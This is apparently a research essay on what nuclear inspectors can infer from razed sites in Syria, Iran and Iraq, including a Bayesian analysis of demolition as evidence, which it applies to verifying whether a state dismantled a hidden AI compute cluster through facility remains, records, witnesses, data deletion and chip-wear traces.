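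Access seemed possible for a few days in June 2026. On 22 June the US vice president, JD Vance, said Iran would let inspectors return. The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for inspections of the bombed facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026). On 24 June Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of an interim US-Iran deal, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). But in mid-November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

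### Detection, explanation and accounting

| Site | Sanitizing | Access interval | Who took samples | Uranium found | What the IAEA could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Kibar | Salvage, demolition, burial | 291 days | IAEA | Processed natural | Very likely a reactor (2011); fuel found elsewhere in 2026 |
| Lavizan-Shian | Demolition, soil removal | 13 to 14 months | IAEA | None | Concluded that Iran used undeclared metal; metal missing |
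| Kalaye Electric | Rebuilding, repainting | About 1 month; 6 months to sampling | IAEA | Low-enriched and highly enriched | Iran admitted centrifuge tests; much of the contamination probably foreign |
| Parchin | Rebuilding, washing, new asphalt | About 3 years | Iranian technicians | Some particles | Rejected Iran's account; particles unexplained in 2015 |
| Turquzabad | Removal of containers, scraping, new earth and rubble | 148 days | IAEA | Processed natural, low-enriched | Source of some particles; container contents missing |
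| Marivan | Demolition | 13 months | IAEA | Depleted | Concluded that Iran tested explosives; unsure about planned later tests |
| Varamin | Removal of equipment, demolition, scraping | About 13 months | IAEA | Processed natural | Concluded that it was a pilot plant; material missing |
| Mojdeh | Demolition, removal of rubble | No entry by mid-November 2026 | Nobody | Not sampled | Nothing from the site itself |

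The access intervals depend on when each site was exposed, which is not always clear. The Turquzabad interval starts with Netanyahu's speech, but Iran may have realised the yard was at risk when Israel revealed that it had the archive, 298 days before the inspectors came. The Varamin interval starts when the IAEA raised the site in 2019, but the IAEA was already asking about the kind of work done there in 2003, and Iran razed the plant the following year. Albright and colleagues considered that timing significant.

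Six of the seven sampled sites tested positive for uranium. In this small group, a longer delay did not make a positive result less likely. Inspectors found no uranium at Lavizan-Shian about three months after a satellite photographed the bare ground, but they found it at Varamin sixteen years after the demolition. Crews had scraped the ground at both sites. Varamin had processed ore and handled heavily contaminated cylinders, whereas the IAEA's allegation about Lavizan-Shian concerns a small amount of metal. Inspectors at Varamin also had old photographs to compare with the remaining buildings and landscape. Either difference could explain the results.

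Delay did more harm to the search for missing material. A particle can show what kind of uranium was present, but not how much. To account for material, inspectors have to weigh and measure it, or check reliable records against what is left. If they had reached Turquzabad while the containers were there, they could have opened them. Instead, the IAEA cannot account for the uranium from Varamin and Turquzabad, just as it cannot account for the metal from Lavizan-Shian.

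A quicker visit would not necessarily have answered every question. The IAEA learned most at Kalaye and al-Kibar, where a government eventually supplied information. Iran's government decided to cooperate under pressure, while Syria's new government had no reason to protect the old one's secrets. At the other sites, the IAEA reached firm conclusions about past work, which Iran disputes. In June 2025, Grossi said that despite years of consultations, Iran had not credibly explained the particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, according to Global Issues' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025).

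### Why a day's notice came too late

The IAEA asked for access to Varamin and Marivan only after they had been cleared, as it had at al-Kibar and Lavizan-Shian, so a shorter notice period would have made no difference at any of the four sites. Most of the buildings at Varamin had been gone for over fifteen years when the request came. At Marivan, the main demolition ended in December 2019 and the IAEA asked for access the following month.

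The IAEA had a chance to reach Turquzabad before it was cleared. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in 2018, so inspectors could have asked to visit at a day's notice. Israel told the IAEA about the yard that summer, while the containers were still there, according to Albright and colleagues, but the IAEA did not request a visit. After Netanyahu's speech, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, stressed that the agency was independent and needed to review other parties' information rigorously. The IAEA could not confirm the public reports at first, so it watched the yard by satellite. It first questioned Iran in January 2019, more than three months after almost all the containers had gone.

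The IAEA had good reason to check the information first. If it demanded entry whenever a government passed on a tip, states could use it to harass rivals or to look inside rivals' military bases. But the checking took longer than emptying the yard, and the 24-hour notice period begins only once the agency decides to request access.

Marivan shows the same problem, even though the IAEA noticed the demolition as it happened. The agency asked Iran to stop in July 2019, sent detailed questions in August and requested access in January 2020, about six months after its first warning. Iran then refused access for another seven months. A shorter notice period would not have shortened either delay. The IAEA would have needed to decide sooner to request access and to have some way of making Iran comply.

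Quick entry would have been more useful at Kalaye and Parchin, where crews made changes after Iran knew that the IAEA was interested. But the IAEA had no right at the time to visit either site at a day's notice. Iran signed its Additional Protocol in December 2003, after the changes at Kalaye. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2006 and did not resume until January 2016, and crews altered Parchin between those dates.

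### The sites nobody found

The table includes only sites that somebody found out about. It would omit any site that a state cleaned before anyone suspected it and then kept secret. The uranium found at six of the seven sampled sites is therefore weak evidence about a state's chances of hiding a site completely.

Varamin was nearly such a case. Iran demolished it in 2004, and the public did not know about it for the next sixteen years. In June 2020, after the IAEA had described the plant without naming it, Albright and colleagues still knew of no suspect site other than Lavizan-Shian that Iran had razed in that period. The IAEA located Varamin by comparing ground photographs with satellite images. Without those photographs, inspectors would probably never have gone there, and the uranium particles in the soil would have gone undetected.

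Undiscovered sites could make inspectors' success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose states had cleaned twenty sites where they had handled undeclared uranium, and inspectors never learned about thirteen of them. If inspectors sampled the other seven and found uranium at six, they would have succeeded at 86 per cent of the sites they sampled but only 30 per cent of all the cleaned sites. Nobody can calculate the real rate because the number of hidden sites is unknown.

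The choice of where to sample introduces another bias. The IAEA usually asks to visit a site only when it already has strong information about it, and it did not return to Lavizan-Shian because it saw no value in another visit. This makes positive results more common than they would be at cleaned sites chosen at random. Bias also arises because a perfectly cleaned site looks the same to inspectors as one that never held uranium. If they sample it and find nothing, they may drop it from their list of suspects.

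The cases also have a lot in common. Seven of the eight sites are in Iran, and at least four belonged to the same weapons programme or stored what was left of it. The archive contains information about several of them. Another government might clean its sites more thoroughly or keep fewer photographs of them.

The archive could partly correct for these biases, because it records the programme's sites whether or not foreign governments had noticed them at the time. According to Albright and colleagues, it discusses roughly 15 major sites and facilities besides the four in the IAEA's 2025 report. Sampling all the ones Iran has since cleaned would give a better idea of how often uranium survives. But Iran would have to let the inspectors in, and some of the programme's work may not have involved uranium.

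## Whether razing a site is evidence of guilt

Clearing a site removes evidence, but outsiders then have to explain why it was cleared. The usual argument about al-Kibar, made in al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026), is that Syria seemed to have something to hide because it cleared the remains very quickly and invited no journalists, though a press visit would have been an easy way to allay suspicion. Lawyers call this reasoning an adverse inference, which treats the destruction of evidence as a reason to believe it was incriminating.

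Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The state knew that others suspected the site.
2. It demolished the site in a hurry or at considerable cost.
3. The demolition removed evidence that would have cleared the state if it was innocent.
4. The site was therefore probably illicit.

### How well the premises fit the two cases

Syria knew that al-Kibar was under suspicion, because Israel had just bombed it. It is less clear what Iran knew about suspicions of Lavizan-Shian. The opposition group named the site in May 2003 as a biological weapons centre, and the nuclear allegation came only after the demolition. If Iran razed the site to hide nuclear work, it was probably acting on what it knew inspectors might find there, not on a public accusation.

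Iran gave up more by demolishing its site than Syria did. Syria cleared a wreck it could no longer use, while Iran pulled down buildings that defence institutes had been using, although Iran lost nothing extra if the city was about to take the land anyway. The seven weeks Syria took are weak evidence of haste without knowing how fast armies usually clear bombed buildings. Stronger evidence is that Syrian crews covered parts of the wreck while they worked, since people who only want to clear rubble have no need to hide it.

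If Syria was innocent, it could have gained a lot from preserving the wreck. The remains of a missile building would have contained no radiation shield or spent-fuel pond, and inspectors could have seen that in a day. By razing Lavizan-Shian, Iran gave up the chance of clean samples from an intact laboratory. But this argument holds only if the state trusted the inspectors to be fair and had nothing else to protect.

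Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the government preferred inspectors not to see something, not that the thing was nuclear.

### Innocent reasons to raze a site

A government may raze a site to protect a lawful secret. Inspectors who walk through a missile workshop can learn what the missiles are, how many the army has and who supplied the parts, and the government may fear that this information will reach its enemies. Syria had reason to fear this, because an enemy had just bombed the site. However, President Bashar al-Assad undermined this explanation a few weeks after the strike, when he told the BBC that the building was "related to the military" but still under construction, with nothing in it. If so, Syria would have had little to hide there except the building's design.

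A bombed state also has a good reason to stop the attacker from assessing the damage. Photographs of a wreck show whether the bombs penetrated, which equipment survived and whether a second strike is worthwhile. Covering and clearing the wreck quickly hides this, which is sensible whether the building was a reactor or a barracks. This is probably the best innocent explanation for why Syria covered and cleared the site so quickly. It doesn't explain why Syria kept the debris from the IAEA for years afterwards, when Israel no longer needed to plan a second strike.

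Some bombs fail to explode, and crews may find it safest to blow them up where they lie and bury the remains. This could also explain the explosions that Grossi thinks Syrian authorities may have set off. UN inspectors in Iraq stopped digging up destroyed bombs at a firing range in 1997 because of the danger from unexploded munitions. But Syrian crews had managed to salvage working equipment from the wreck first. If they then found pieces of Israeli munitions, Syria had a strong reason to show them to the IAEA, because it blamed those munitions for the uranium particles.

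None of this applies to Lavizan-Shian, which nobody had bombed. Iran said the city of Tehran had reclaimed the land. Cities do reclaim land from ministries, and new owners often want the buildings gone, but the timing is harder to explain. If the ministry was bound to lose the site at some point within twenty years, with every month equally likely, the chance of losing it in the ten months after the opposition group named it would be about 4 per cent. The timing would be much less surprising if a land dispute had already been close to a decision before May 2003, so the dates on Iran's documents would be the most useful thing about them, if the documents are genuine.

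### Adverse inference in court

Courts have a similar problem when one side destroys evidence the other side needed, which lawyers call spoliation. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop and got back only the empty setting. When the goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, the judge told the jury to presume that they were the finest that would fit the setting.

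Modern courts are more cautious. Under a US federal rule in force since 2015, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. Gross carelessness is not enough. The party must also have had a duty to preserve the records, a duty that generally begins once it can foresee a lawsuit.

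These conditions resemble the premises about knowledge and purpose in the argument about razing, but a court can test them more easily because a judge can question the people who gave the order and punish them for lying. The IAEA could do neither in Syria or Iran. A standard safeguards agreement also contains no general ban on demolishing buildings.

Courts also draw adverse inferences to deter parties from destroying evidence, which more of them would do if it could win them the case. A judge may accept some risk of error for that purpose. The need for deterrence can justify a penalty, but it doesn't make it more likely that a particular building was a reactor.

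The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 concerned British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled the area and the evidence there, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no adverse inference from the refusal.

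### The IAEA's "reasonable" inferences

In its May 2011 report on Syria, the IAEA used a looser standard than *Corfu Channel* did, requiring only a "reasonable" inference from all the available information. It noted that this standard dates from the early years of safeguards and applies to findings of compliance as well as breach. The standard sets no numerical threshold, and the IAEA chose the words "very likely" to describe how strongly the evidence pointed to a reactor.

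The agency did not count the demolition as evidence against Syria. None of the four main findings behind its assessment depended on the demolition, and the agency mentioned the cleared debris only as a reason it had lost "substantial information". This restraint made the assessment harder to attack, because a critic with an innocent explanation for the demolition would still have had to answer all four findings.

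One of Syria's alterations did contribute to the assessment. Syria connected the river pumps to the civilian water treatment plant only after the bombing, then told the IAEA that the pumps were meant to supply the plant. An alteration that matches a false account is better evidence of guilt than rubble removal, which can have many reasons.

The IAEA also had to rely on inference because it could not inspect the building. According to *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs, 2011), Amano, the agency's director general at the time, considered a special inspection a "non-starter" because of the political risk if Syria refused. Hibbs thought Amano was unlikely to say the building was definitely a reactor unless inspectors got first-hand access, and recalled that the United States had gone to war in 2003 after wrongly claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

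Iran still objects to how the IAEA handled the Syrian case. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission in Vienna, was delivered on the day the board closed the file and argues that conclusions should not rest solely on other governments' information, satellite images or "uncorroborated inferences". The principle is reasonable, though Iran has an interest in it because of its own sites. But the IAEA's 2011 assessment did not rest solely on such evidence, because the agency also had its own samples and had seen the pumps running.

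### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 30 per cent of suspected sites are illicit, that states raze 80 per cent of the illicit ones, and that they also raze 20 per cent of the innocent ones. Of 100 suspected sites, 30 are illicit and states raze 24 of those. The other 70 are innocent and states raze 14. That makes 38 razed sites, of which 24 were illicit:

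probability that a razed site was illicit = (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

Razing roughly doubles the probability in this example, but more than one razed site in three was innocent. The result depends heavily on how often innocent states raze suspected sites:

| Share of innocent sites that states raze | Probability that a razed site was illicit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 87% |
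| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 30% |

In the last row, innocent and guilty states raze their sites equally often, so a demolition is not evidence either way. Nobody knows how often innocent states actually raze their sites. Demolitions at suspect sites get attention when they look sinister, while innocent ones seldom appear in IAEA reports, so analysts who rely on famous cases will probably underestimate the rate.

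The strength of the evidence also differs between the two sites. Al-Kibar had been bombed, and most governments would clear a bombed building sooner or later. If states clear 95 per cent of illicit bombed sites and 60 per cent of innocent ones, clearing raises the probability that a site was illicit from 30 to only about 40 per cent. Lavizan-Shian was intact, so its demolition would be stronger evidence, unless the land dispute was real and had begun before the site was exposed.

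"Innocent" also covers two kinds of site. Suppose that 35 of the 70 innocent sites are secret but lawful military sites, of which states raze 60 per cent, and the other 35 are ordinary civilian sites, of which they raze 10 per cent. A razed site then has about a 49 per cent chance of being illicit, a 43 per cent chance of being a lawful military secret, and a 7 per cent chance of being an ordinary civilian site. In this example, razing is strong evidence that a site was secret but weak evidence of whether the secret was illicit or lawful.

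The probability also depends on how many suspected sites are illicit to begin with. If only 5 per cent are, the original razing rates of 80 and 20 per cent give a probability of about 17 per cent that a razed site is illicit. A starting share as low as 5 per cent is plausible when suspicion comes from intelligence tips. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), governments referred various alleged biological weapons sites in Iraq to UN inspectors. None of the sites inspected on that basis turned out to have been involved, and three plants that had been involved were not among those referred.

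### Iraq's secret destruction of 1991

The most important counterexample is Iraq, which destroyed evidence that could have cleared it and was then wrongly believed to be hiding weapons. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The first inspectors came from UNSCOM, which was replaced by UNMOVIC in 1999.

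Iraq declared some weapons and kept others back. In early July 1991, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, ordered the destruction of weapons and related items without telling the inspectors. Iraq later said it wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (Kerr, 2006) describes a 2006 CIA review that concluded Iraq had been reacting to unexpectedly thorough inspections.

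Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed some weapons. It had kept back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to a UN briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Destroying weapons secretly broke the Security Council's resolution. Iraq also said it had destroyed most of the records, so inspectors could not check how much it had made or destroyed.

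During the same months, Iraq cleaned its biological weapons sites to deceive the inspectors. Before the first biological team arrived in August 1991, it removed documents, decontaminated and renovated buildings, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories. Inspectors sampled Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, that September, and the laboratory found nothing. Iraq did not admit until July 1995 that it had mass-produced biological agents there. Outsiders would have been right to treat the cleaned plants as evidence of guilt, but wrong to conclude that Iraq still had the missing weapons. They would have struggled to distinguish the two cases, because the same government was destroying evidence to hide a programme and destroying weapons to get rid of them.

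Greater openness did not restore Iraq's credibility. After Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq gave inspectors boxes of documents from his chicken farm and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. According to Kerr, the disclosures confirmed that Iraq had misled the inspectors and led to more intrusive inspections. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both new revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions would end.

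Iraq tried to prove part of its account by excavating the Al Azzizziyah firing range, where it said it had destroyed 157 R-400 aircraft bombs filled with biological agents in 1991. UNSCOM had accounted for 24 of them before the 1997 excavation stopped. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003, and UNMOVIC inspectors verified what it recovered. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) lists eight intact bombs and parts of 96 others. A laboratory found fragments of anthrax DNA in liquid from two of the intact bombs, along with the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the anthrax.

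This brought the total to 128 of 157 bombs, and the laboratory results supported Iraq's account of how it had made the contents harmless. But 29 bombs were still missing when the inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion. Even digging up all 157 might not have settled whether Iraq had made any others, because Iraq had raised the number of R-400 bombs it said it had made from 1,200 to 1,550, and the base plates of the biological bombs looked the same as those of the chemical ones.

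Two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) set out an adverse inference about Iraq's anthrax. Iraq said it had stored its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam during the Gulf War and destroyed it there in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq had moved the anthrax elsewhere before the bombing. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought the anthrax back just when it expected inspectors there. It therefore doubted that Iraq had destroyed the anthrax as claimed, and stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived and might still exist.

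Each step in UNMOVIC's reasoning was plausible, but its conclusion that the anthrax still existed was wrong. By 2006 UNMOVIC thought that Iraq had destroyed all its bulk agents in 1991. After the invasion, Iraqi scientists told investigators that they had destroyed anthrax in 1991 near a presidential palace in Baghdad. If so, UNMOVIC was right to doubt Iraq's account of where the destruction took place. A government can make false statements about destroyed evidence for reasons other than hiding what is left.

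In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably had a chemical stockpile of up to 500 tonnes and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission later found, in its Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, that analysts had begun with a reasonable hypothesis but came to presume it was true. They required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some took contradictory information as a sign of further deception. They treated every possible observation as more likely if Iraq was guilty. Under Bayes' rule this cannot be right, because if finding weapons raises the probability of guilt, searching well and finding none must lower it.

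The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also found no evidence that Iraq had kept any long-range Scud-type missiles, according to the summary of its findings that opens with *Regime Strategic Intent*. But it concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq was therefore guilty of having had the weapons, of hiding them and perhaps of planning to make more, but not of having the stockpiles its accusers said it had in 2003.

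The Iraqi case can also mislead analysts into presuming innocence. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* compared Iran's landscaping of a suspect site, apparently Parchin, to the behavior of Iraqi officials, who had often acted as if they had something to hide when they did not. The warning against inferring guilt was sensible, but samples later taken from Parchin contained uranium particles, and the archive that Israel seized described nuclear weapons work there.

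### What razing supports, alone and with other evidence

Razing alone is a good reason to investigate and to withhold assurance. Inspectors can ask for the debris, the salvaged equipment and the people who gave the orders, and they can look for related sites before those are cleared too. In June 2003, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items existed (Blix 2003). But he also said that other countries could not be confident that Iraq's programmes had ended if Iraq did not supply evidence. Inspectors can therefore refuse to clear a state that has destroyed its own proof, without declaring it guilty.

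Combined with other evidence, razing can help turn a suspicion into a firm conclusion. Suppose inspectors also find something ten times as likely at an illicit site as at an innocent one. If the probability that the site is illicit starts at 30 per cent, that finding alone would raise it to about 81 per cent, and adding the razing from the first example would raise it to about 94 per cent. The specific finding accounts for most of the increase, and the combined figure holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A state's refusal to show the rubble, for example, is not fully independent of its decision to remove it, because the same secret, lawful or not, could explain both.

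The evidence that al-Kibar was a reactor was already strong without the demolition. The razing of Lavizan-Shian fits the IAEA's account of undeclared nuclear work, but Iran could also have razed the site to hide a different military secret, so the razing cannot show whether the documents about the uranium disc are genuine. It also does not show that Iran still has the metal, just as Iraq's failure to account for its anthrax was not enough evidence that any remained.

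## What traces an AI cluster would leave

If a government razed a building suspected of holding an AI cluster, the demolition alone would be as ambiguous as the one at Lavizan-Shian, so inspectors would have to look for other evidence. At al-Kibar and most of the Iranian sites, they found uranium particles, which helped show what kind of work was done there. An AI cluster would leave a lot of evidence of its size and cost, but very little of what it had computed.

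### Four things to show

Inspectors might need to show that a cluster existed, how large it was, what it computed, and whether a model trained on it still exists. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

Evidence for one of these may reveal nothing about the others. An empty hall with a large cooling plant suggests that somebody ran many computers there, but those computers could have been used to forecast the weather. Invoices for 10,000 chips show how many a state bought, but not whether it trained a forbidden model on them. Weights on a seized drive prove that a model exists, but may not show where it was trained.

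| Trace | Did a cluster exist? | How large was it? | What did it compute? | Does a model survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, substation, cooling plant | Suggestive | Upper limit | No | No |
| Recovered chips | Strong, if something ties them to the site | Lower limit | Almost nothing | No |
| Purchase records | Show purchase, not use | Good | No | No |
| Power bills | Suggestive | Rough | Very little | No |
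| Logs, code, research notes | Strong | Good | Best evidence | Sometimes |
| Builders and suppliers | Strong | Good | Little | No |
| Researchers | Strong | Good | Good | Only copies they know of |
| Weights on a drive | Somewhere, at some time | Rough | Partial | Yes |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking what states do with the computing power they declare from checking that they have no hidden clusters. A hidden cluster that a state has already dismantled is a harder case, because nobody monitored it and there are no running chips left to measure.

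### The stripped building

Once the chips are removed, the most conspicuous remains are the power and cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of either system limits how many chips the hall could have run.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A cluster of that size would normally need an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of the rest do.

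Koopmanschap and Barten use this mismatch to look for working clusters, but it could also be detectable after a demolition. The foundations would show how big the building was, and the pipes, tower bases and transformer pads would show how much heat and power it handled. The IAEA reasoned similarly from the pumps at al-Kibar.

Electrical capacity is a poor guide to computing power unless inspectors know which chips were in the hall. The computing power chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). A state that refitted a hall with chips three years newer could therefore get about four times the computing power from the same electricity supply.

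The remains may not show that a site housed an AI cluster. Cryptocurrency mines also need a lot of power and cooling, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such sites in the United States, the largest with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. An AI cluster differs from a mine in its internal network, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Dense runs of optical fibre would therefore suggest a cluster, but scientific supercomputers have them too, and crews can remove fibre much more easily than a foundation.

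Smaller clusters leave less distinctive remains. About 1,000 H100s need only air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, which a lorry could take away whole. Some useful research needs even fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and eight chips would leave no structural trace worth looking for.

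### Records and witnesses

A state that strips its own building can't remove the records its suppliers hold. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so makers of chillers and transformers may have useful records too. The spending is also hard to hide in a company's accounts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large 2024 model, would cost about $441 million under the rules of one draft agreement. A government could hide that much more easily in a secret military budget.

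Electricity bills would show roughly how much energy a site used. A 10-megawatt cluster running for 90 days would use 21.6 million kilowatt-hours at a nearly constant rate day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly flat loads. A state could also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

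Baker and colleagues consider how to find hidden clusters and verify that none exist. They class supplier records, financial audits and satellite images as supplementary because a determined state could get around each of them, for example by forging documents or building underground. These sources become more useful once a site has been exposed, because analysts know which old images and companies to check. This is why images of al-Kibar taken before and just after the bombing were valuable.

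The best evidence of what a cluster computed would be the logs of the jobs it ran, the code, the training data and the researchers' notes. Scher observes that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail that a search of files and computers could recover. But unlike chip purchases, which usually involve foreign companies, these records can stay inside the building, so the state may hold every copy.

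That makes witnesses more important. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical papers on AI models from 2023 and 2024, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit many people who built and maintained the data centres.

However, the witnesses know different things. An electrician could describe the size of the hall but probably wouldn't know what the chips were computing. A researcher would know what the model was for, but perhaps not whether a security officer had taken a copy. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could rely on a small, well-vetted team, and that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know. AI systems can replace researchers more easily than builders, so automation would mostly remove the witnesses who know what the cluster computed.

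### No equivalent of uranium dust

Uranium dust is hard to remove completely and can help identify the work that released it. Computation leaves no known equivalent. A chip takes in electricity and gives off heat, which soon disperses. A demolished data centre might leave copper, solder, coolant or glass fibre in the soil, but these would show only that the building had contained electronics, not which programs the machines had run.

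Even if computing did leave a physical residue, it might not show whether a cluster had trained a harmful model. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a harmful model requires the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in code and data, so the residue would probably be the same for both.

The record of what a cluster did is digital. A complete training log could show more than any dust particle can, including which data the developers used, how long they trained and what they were trying to achieve. But a careful owner can erase a digital record completely, which is harder to do with dust. If a drive is encrypted, destroying the key makes everything on it unreadable at once. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this method as commonly used across all encrypted media.

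An owner who deletes files carelessly may leave much of the data behind. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) reports tests in which researchers recovered all the data from flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives, after using the ordinary delete and erase commands in Windows and Linux. Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, explain that flash memory can keep the original data in blocks the system no longer manages, even after a user has deleted the file. They also propose ways to delete such data securely and check that the deletion worked. Inspectors could therefore hope to find leftover files only if the state had been hurried or incompetent, whereas uranium dust can survive even a competent clean-up.

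The weights are the hardest thing to trace. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Shavit warns that once somebody has trained a model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. The uranium metal missing from Lavizan-Shian is also hard to find, but if inspectors recovered it, Iran would no longer have it. Seizing one copy of a model would leave the state with any other copies it had made, and no search of a site could prove that every copy was gone.

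### What wear on a chip reveals

Chips change slightly as they age. A transistor held in one state for a long time slows a little and partly recovers afterwards. The effect depends on whether the circuit was holding a 0 or a 1, so data can leave a faint imprint after the owner erases it.

Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Pentimento* on FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring a user can reconfigure, including some rented from Amazon. In their scenario, one user leaves a secret value on a route through the chip for some hours. The cloud company then wipes the chip and rents it to a second user, who loads a sensor that times signals along the same route. The second user measures how the transistors recover and infers whether each bit was a 0 or a 1.

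The method works only if the second user knows the layout of the first user's design and the value stayed in place long enough to leave an imprint, which gradually fades.

*Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) describes a similar effect in SRAM, a fast type of memory. After long use, a cell becomes more likely to start up holding the opposite of the bit it stored. The researchers recovered part of an image by comparing how a memory chip started up before and after use, and recovered more by combining data from six chips that had stored the same image. An inspector using this method would therefore need to know how the chip started up when it was new.

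Both methods are poorly suited to an AI cluster. Training changes the weights at every step, and the chips keep them in high-bandwidth memory, which works differently from SRAM and FPGA wiring. A chip that runs a finished model uses the same weights for much longer, but neither study tested whether AI chips retain a readable imprint of them. For now, this research offers no practical way to recover a model from a wiped cluster.

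Wear is better evidence that somebody used a chip. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) estimates how long devices were in use from the start-up values of their memory. *Silicon Dating* (2020) uses the same kind of values to distinguish used chips from new ones. Its method lost only about 7 per cent of accuracy after the chips had gone six weeks without power, so storing chips for a while would not necessarily hide that they had been running.

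AI chips also store some records. According to the manual for NVIDIA's monitoring software, its chips store lifetime counts of memory errors, and users cannot use the software to clear these counts on chips from the Ampere generation (2020) or later. The chips also store their cumulative running time. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* shows that the chips record memory repairs in a small permanent store on the board.

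Inspectors who found a warehouse of chips could use these records to tell unused stock from machines that had run for months. They could also use the running time to calculate the most the chips could have computed. At the speed Shavit assumes, 10,000 H100s running continuously for 90 days could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Four proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so this maximum would rule out a violation only under agreements with limits above it.

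None of these permanent records shows what the chips computed. NVIDIA's software can keep a list of the processes a chip has run, but an administrator has to switch this on and can clear the list at any time, and newer entries overwrite old ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that recognises hidden training from measurements taken while chips are running. Inspectors would need measurements from before the clean-up to use it on a cluster that a state later dismantled.

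### Fingerprints that chips could keep

Chips could be designed to leave traces that computation does not leave naturally. In Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would interrupt its work at random moments and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The chip would then compute a hash, a short code that is practically unique to that copy, and save the hash where the owner could not alter it.

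Shavit's example assumes an average of one such fingerprint per chip every ten days. After a 30-day training run, about 95 per cent of the chips would have at least one. If the state then destroyed 9,900 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors found the remaining 100, about 95 of those would carry a fingerprint of the training. This is the closest parallel to uranium dust, because the evidence would be spread over thousands of chips and the state would have to deal with all of them.

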